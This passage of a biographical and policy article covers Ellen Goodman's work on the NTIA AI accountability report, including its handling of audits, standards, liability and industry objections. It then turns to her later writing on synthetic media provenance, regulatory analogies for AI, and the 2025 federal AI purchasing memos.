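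The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offered a model for matching scrutiny to risk. It sorts medical devices into three classes. Before sale, most devices in the lowest class need no review, most in the middle class require a notification to the FDA, and most in the highest class need its approval. NTIA thought notification might suit AI systems of limited risk, but warned that it could slow or discourage development. NTIA also admired the FDA's database of adverse incidents, which collects reports about products already in use. The proposed national database of AI failures follows the same principle, but could fill up with trivial reports if poorly managed.

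Goodman was more selective when she spoke for herself. She told Kraus that requiring approval before release, as with drugs, was probably a poor model for most AI. But she valued drug regulation for having forced companies to learn how their own products worked and disclose it. She admired financial audits because their common structure makes companies comparable. For the largest proprietary models, whose risks might be systemic and unpredictable, she suggested something like bank supervision, in which companies would exchange much more information with the government. NTIA's report has no section on bank supervision among the models it considers.

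### Standards bodies, auditors and liability

Goodman said at the start of her April 2024 conversation with the Technology Policy Institute that she was speaking in a personal academic capacity. She expressed doubts about the private organisations that write technical standards, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. She thought they were good at agreeing on vocabulary and on ways to measure reliability, or fairness where the law already has a clear rule against discrimination, but badly placed to decide how much fairness to give up for robustness or privacy, because such trade-offs are value judgments.

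NTIA had made a milder version of this point in Goodman's report, writing that standards bodies hesitate to settle policy and value debates and "may not be equipped" to do so. A standard may specify how to measure a risk without setting the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so compliance does not prove that a system is safe enough. NTIA concluded that law or regulation has to set the norms.

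The agency also wanted a wider range of people to help write the standards. Civil society groups often cannot afford to send staff to years of meetings, as companies can. Just reading the standards that commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700. Goodman suggested grants to help nonprofits take part. Grants would make the process fairer, but would not by themselves give a standards body the authority to decide a question of public values.

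Goodman also had doubts about auditors. Firms such as the specialist company ORCAA and the large accounting firms PwC and Deloitte already offered AI audits, and many were writing their own criteria. She thought this could work when an audit was narrow and its criteria were clear. She did not think it realistic for one auditor to certify a system on everything from energy use to human rights, and said there might never be an audit system that could. In its report, NTIA accepts that comprehensive evaluation is possible "in theory" and proposes a modular approach, with common standards for all systems and extra ones for particular industries or types of model. Goodman's view implies that buyers should ask what an auditor examined before relying on a seal of approval.

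Goodman went further than NTIA on liability. The agency gave reasons for holding developers responsible, since they know most about how a model works, and deployers, since they choose how to use it, but it did not divide liability between them. Goodman told Kraus that most of it should fall on deployers, who understand the risks better, while developers should mainly owe disclosure and access. She would hold a company that runs a chatbot on its own model liable because it is both developer and deployer. Her position depends on good disclosures from developers, since a small business that deploys a model based on a vague model card may know less about its dangers than the developer does.

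### Objections and reception

Companies, a law firm and civil society groups raised most of the main objections in their 2023 comments, and NTIA replied to many of them in Goodman's report. Industry's most common objection was that compulsory audits were premature. TechNet, a technology trade group, took this view, and the HR Policy Association argued that no mature standards existed for judging bias in hiring systems. NTIA accepted that the standards were immature but thought that requirements would speed their development. Until the standards matured, it said, auditors should disclose their methods so that others could judge them. The slow growth of financial auditing gives this reply some support, though it also suggests that early AI audits may be poor.

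The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. NTIA answered that shared standards would spare each sector from developing its own, and that auditors could build on companies' internal assessments. It also noted a comment that audits cost little compared with developing a system, though this is less reassuring for a small firm adapting somebody else's model than for a large AI laboratory.

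OpenAI and Microsoft supported licences for the most capable AI models, while Engine, which represents startups, warned that licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. NTIA called it impractical to certify all AI systems before release but did not rule out doing so for some high-risk ones. It acknowledged that the benefits had to be weighed against the need to keep the market easy to enter, but did not explain how to weigh them.

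The law firm DLA Piper favoured compulsory measures for serious risks and voluntary incentives elsewhere, which is close to NTIA's final position. The firm also warned that greater transparency could infringe privacy and intellectual property and make models easier to manipulate. NTIA responded by proposing that the public get plain-language information and that only trusted groups, including government, see sensitive material.

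Civil society groups worried more that audits would achieve too little. Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that relying on audits tends to strengthen the leading companies, and that companies should have to prove their products are not harmful. NTIA agreed that companies should bear the burden of proof, but kept audits central to its plan. Other groups feared that auditors would be lenient with the clients who pay them. The agency proposed certification for auditors and enough federal expertise to check their work. It admitted that strict independence rules would shrink an already small supply of auditors, at least at first.

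The Cordell Institute, an academic centre, objected that transparency rules and bias checks are "half-measures" unless the law also holds companies liable for harm. NTIA accepted this point in principle in its accountability chain but left the liability rules for later.

After publication, Davidson said that AI needed accountability to reach its full potential, according to Rutgers' *Law Professor Authors Report Guiding Federal AI Regulation*. Sarah Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute said that the report dwelt on the downsides of AI and did not seem to cover the government's own use of it. Goodman agreed with both points and said that the executive order and guidance from the White House budget office dealt with federal use. She was encouraged that Congress had a new bill to fund public datasets and computing power and that the government's AI Safety Institute was hiring, though she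 did not claim that the report had caused either. Both developments fell under the programme's support measures, which require the least of companies. Goodman told Kraus that Congress would have to fund better government evaluation of AI, and that whether the new federal bodies lasted would depend on the November election.

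## Work on synthetic media and government use of AI since 2024

After leaving NTIA in spring 2024, Goodman returned to Rutgers and also began teaching at Yale. Her June 2025 curriculum vitae on the Rutgers Law School site lists a visiting professorship at Yale Law School in 2024, and Yale Law School's *Administration and Faculty* lists her as a visiting professor again for fall 2026. Her contributor biography at Tech Policy Press gives her title as Florence Rogatz Visiting Professor in the Practice of Law. She has also served as an AI advisor to Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro.

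The same curriculum vitae lists a book, *Algorithmic City*, under contract with Oxford University Press. It follows a decade of research on the software that cities buy and on Sidewalk Labs' plans for Toronto. An unfinished paper on the navigation app Waze and the "public right of way" appears to continue that work. Two other papers in progress, "AI and the regulation of 'trust'" and "Provenance, Authenticity, and Truth", concern how people can know where a picture, recording or text came from, a subject she began to focus on after leaving government.

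### Default to distrust

Synthetic media are text, images, audio and video generated or altered with AI. Goodman gave a keynote on them on 20 September 2024 at TPRC52, a communications policy conference in Washington. RIIPL gives the keynote's title as "Default to Distrust: Synthetic Content Policy and the Epistemic Storm". She spoke on the same theme that month at a Case Western law review symposium, and the review published her article *Synthetic Content: Default to Distrust* (Goodman 2025).

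She described that pivot in her interview with Kraus, released ten days before the keynote. One approach is to try to mark everything that AI makes, in which case people will tend to assume that unmarked content is real. The other, authentication, lets sources prove that content is their own, and people can treat the rest as possibly synthetic. Goodman thought authentication was probably more robust, though it covers much less content. Forgers have good reason to remove an AI mark, whereas credible publishers want their proof to work.

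Goodman did not mean that synthetic content is bad. In *Synthetic Content*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, Spivack (2024) notes that generative AI helps people with speech impairments communicate. Goodman told Kraus that whether platforms should show synthetic content to fewer people was a separate question, and that much disinformation involves no fakery.

General distrust also helps liars. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage wrongdoers gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Authentication protects a news agency from this better than it protects a bystander who films a police beating on an old phone. When people distrust video by default, the bystander's real footage starts out no more credible than a fabrication.

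### Four uses of provenance

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it changed. Goodman told Kraus that people use the word for four purposes, and that anyone reading a provenance bill should work out which of them the bill serves.

| Use | Question it answers | Who wants the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing training data | Whose work did the developer use to train the model behind this output? | Copyright holders seeking consent, credit and pay |
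| Marking AI output | Did AI make or alter this? | Platforms, audiences, and developers choosing training data |
| Proving a source | Did this publisher or person really issue it? | Sources that want people to believe them |
| Recording edits | Where did the file begin, and who changed what? | Journalists, researchers and other specialists |

Developers also have reason to identify AI output, because a model trained on too much of it may represent reality less accurately. Goodman pointed to the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include Adobe and Microsoft, as a way to prove where content came from. C2PA software attaches to a file a record of its source, called a manifest, which can also list edits.

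Labelling AI output requires the most judgment. In the summer of 2024, Elon Musk reposted a deepfake of Kamala Harris on X without a label, although X's rules required one for deceptive synthetic content. Musk said it was obviously a parody. Goodman used the episode to show that many labelling rules depend on whether content is deceptive, which is partly a matter of opinion. A rule covering every use of AI would avoid that problem but would also apply to ordinary documents, because word processors and legal databases now have built-in AI assistants.

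### How an image loses its mark

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a C2PA camera. The camera stores a manifest in the file and signs it cryptographically, so that later tampering will show. The photographer then brightens the picture, and the editing software adds that change to the record. Anyone who receives the file can check its source and the edit.

A reader then takes a screenshot, which the phone saves as a new file without the manifest. The reader posts it on one platform, and somebody else adds a caption and reposts it on another. The flood looks the same, but the file contains no evidence of who photographed it. An AI-generated picture loses a label stored in its metadata in the same way. A watermark hidden in the pixels is more likely to survive, but Goodman warned that people can remove or fake watermarks too.

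A fake that has lost its label passes as genuine if viewers assume that unmarked pictures are real. If viewers distrust unmarked pictures instead, they treat the flood photograph as unproven, which is a less dangerous mistake but still a loss.

Goodman suggested that government could help different provenance systems recognise each other's records, and mentioned a proposal to make it illegal to remove provenance information that an author had chosen to include. California's AB 853, passed in 2025, adopts part of this idea. From January 2027, it bars large platforms from knowingly removing such data, though this does not help when the data is lost because someone took a screenshot.

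A broad ban on stripping provenance data could also do harm. In *Holding the Line*, a Princeton report based on a workshop with journalists, researchers and technologists, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) warn that a published manifest may reveal the location of a reporter or an anonymous source. Some news organisations deliberately send photographers into hostile places with cameras that do not use C2PA. A sound law would have to stop platforms from discarding the data for convenience but still let people remove it to protect someone's safety.

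### Disclosure to experts

Goodman told Kraus that disclosing a file's edit history would serve experts, such as journalists and researchers, who could interpret it for everybody else. She distinguished this from "retail disclosure", since she did not expect ordinary users to read the history themselves. The idea offers a way around a problem she had identified twenty years earlier, that information is plentiful and attention scarce, but it depends on institutions that the internet has weakened. Goodman wanted any investment in provenance tools to come with investment in the people who would use them.

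*Synthetic Media Policy* (Goodman, Williams and Hendrix, 2025) sets out the findings of a roundtable that RIIPL and Tech Policy Press held in Washington on 13 December 2024, though these do not reflect every participant's exact views. According to the paper, fact-checking labels have generally had only a modest effect on the spread of disinformation and can lead people to believe unlabeled content. Several participants argued that people judge content more by its source than by information attached to it. Provenance data might therefore be more useful to specialists, including librarians, model developers and people who weigh evidence in legal disputes.

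Participants in the roundtable also thought that businesses in insurance, finance and online commerce might adopt provenance most readily, because they lose money when they cannot trust a document or picture. People who make sexual deepfakes often label them as fake, but the label does nothing to undo the abuse of their victims.

Goodman and colleagues report that a federal court blocked a California law on election deepfakes under the First Amendment, partly out of concern that labels on parody would burden and stigmatise speakers. Her 2014 defence of cigarette warnings supports that concern, because it made an exception for warnings that imply a controversial norm. The idea that people should avoid smoking because it is dangerous is not very controversial, but the idea that they should distrust something because AI altered it is, at least for satire and art.

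The Princeton report is a more independent test than the roundtable, which Goodman helped convene and write up, and its findings are less encouraging. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation that was among the first to adopt C2PA. Its photo-import software stripped out the manifests until the organisation persuaded the vendor to fix the problem. The organisation can now preserve manifests internally, but its publishing system does not support them, so they are lost before readers or outside researchers see the pictures. Reporters also rely heavily on images from social media platforms, which regularly strip metadata. Some of the platforms that do this belong to companies on C2PA's steering committee.

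Even a complete manifest can't establish that an image shows what it is said to show. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph said to show a piece of an Iranian missile at a school. C2PA could show which camera took the picture and how it was edited, but reporters had to consult weapons experts to find out whether the object was an Iranian missile.

When an image has no manifest, reporters may use software that estimates whether AI made it. Reporters at the Princeton workshop said a 70 percent confidence score was of little use because they need to know whether they can publish, and they often cannot explain how the software reached the score. The Washington roundtable had concluded that such software can only ever give a likelihood. Detection therefore cannot give reporters the certainty they want, which strengthens the case for authenticating images at the source.

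On this evidence, Goodman was right about who can use detailed provenance data, but most of those people do not yet receive it. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* points out that authenticity markers also fail when audiences distrust the institutions behind them. A newspaper can verify the flood photograph and still not convince members of the public who no longer trust newspapers.

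### Choosing an analogy

Goodman's "Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI", published in the journal *Critical AI* in 2024, examines four comparisons that advocates of AI regulation use. They liken AI to nuclear weapons, because of catastrophic risk; to consumer products, because of the varied risks to users; to drugs, which need approval before sale; and to pollution, which the law tackles with many tools. According to the abstract on the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law site, she concluded that AI law will have to borrow from many precedents without committing to one.

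That conclusion leaves open which precedent a legislator should use in which case. Goodman gave part of an answer in her interview with Kraus. AI developers like to compare their models to electricity, whose producers cannot know whether a customer will light a house or set off a bomb. Goodman suggested comparing them to chemicals, which also have many uses but whose manufacturers have some limited legal duties. How far the duties should go depends on how much control a developer has over the use of its model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous customer, unlike a developer that has released its model for anyone to download, so it makes sense to give the company information about misuse and some responsibility to act.

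*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers developed many of their tools for predictive systems, such as those that score job applicants, and that some assumptions behind those tools fail for generative AI, which is far more general and adaptable. The same doubt applies to the NTIA report, whose methods Goodman had illustrated with a hiring system.

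### Reason, law and federal AI

Goodman's work became more political in 2025. On 7 March she gave the first Soifer Lecture at the University of Hawaii's law school, and that year the *Hawaii Law Review* published her article "Tyranny.gov: Technologies of Unreason". The two are evidently related, since her CV lists the lecture as "Tyranny.com".

Goodman's lecture, "Technologies of Unreason", drew on Abraham Lincoln's Lyceum Address of 1838 and considered whether Americans should still revere the law and, if so, how that reverence could be "made justifiable and effective" (Richardson Law, 2025). In *January 26, 2025*, the historian Heather Cox Richardson (2025) explains that Lincoln thought passion had served the country's founders but would now tear the country apart, and that citizens should rely on "sober reason" and reverence for the constitution and laws. The lecture's title seems to be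 a response to "sober reason". The next year's speaker took up a very similar question about Lincoln (Richardson Law, 2026), so the theme probably belongs to the lecture series. Goodman's own contribution was to relate it to technology, emphasizing human agency in the face of what the school called "tech-fueled subordination".

The next month, she criticized federal policy more concretely. The White House (2025) had just announced two revised memos from its Office of Management and Budget (OMB), one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, Goodman (2025) wrote that the purchasing memo "all but erases" the version the Biden administration issued in 2024.

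Like NTIA's recommendation on contracting, Biden's memo used federal purchasing to influence the wider market. It called for suppliers to assess risks, test their systems against attack and disclose what they found. The new memo dropped most of this. Agencies no longer had to follow the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and could set their own performance standards. Suppliers of generative AI no longer had to attach watermarks or other provenance data to potentially deceptive content, describe their training data, or promise their best efforts to filter out child abuse images.

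Goodman credited the memo with keeping the chief AI officers whom Biden had placed in federal agencies, though it gave them more responsibility for speeding up purchases than for managing risk. She also credited it with doing more than its predecessor to protect competition, by favouring open models and systems that an agency can move to another supplier. She expected the greatest loss to be in the science of measuring AI, because the government would no longer use its buying power to demand better tests.

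Others saw more continuity. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the guidance on agency use as similar to Biden's, and the Federation of American Scientists also found similar elements, but with more flexibility for each agency. Much of the disagreement comes from reading different documents. Goodman concentrated on purchasing, while the memo on use still gave chief AI officers oversight of risk in "high-impact" systems, as Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* notes. Safeguards for people affected by an agency's AI therefore survived better than her article suggests. Her point about the market still holds, because rules on how an agency uses a product do not require the supplier to change what it sells to everyone else.

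### The NTIA recommendations since January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI at the start of his second term. As Brookings notes, the revocation did not itself undo what agencies had done under the order. NTIA's eight recommendations had no legal force, so the administration had nothing to repeal, but it had abandoned the policy they were meant to follow.

The recommendation on federal suppliers fared worst, because the new purchasing memo removed most of the conditions agencies could have used to carry it out. Agencies must still tell bidders when a high-impact system will carry extra transparency and impact assessment requirements. Some of the central expertise NTIA wanted also survived. Agencies kept the position of chief AI officer, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

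California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These requirements resemble NTIA's proposals for disclosure and a database of AI failures. Goodman had mixed feelings about states regulating the most general models, because California's rules reach far beyond California. She told Kraus that states had a stronger case for defining harms and creating liability for them, a part of accountability that NTIA had largely left to others. At the federal level, she most wanted a data protection law.

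Europe has gone furthest in making AI evaluation compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The EU was drafting the act before NTIA's accountability project began, so these powers do not derive from NTIA's work.

The US government began testing leading models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release.

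This arrangement was closer to the bank-style supervision Goodman had suggested for the largest proprietary models than to NTIA's plan for independent audits, because the companies deal directly with the government. It did not help job applicants rejected by ordinary hiring programs.
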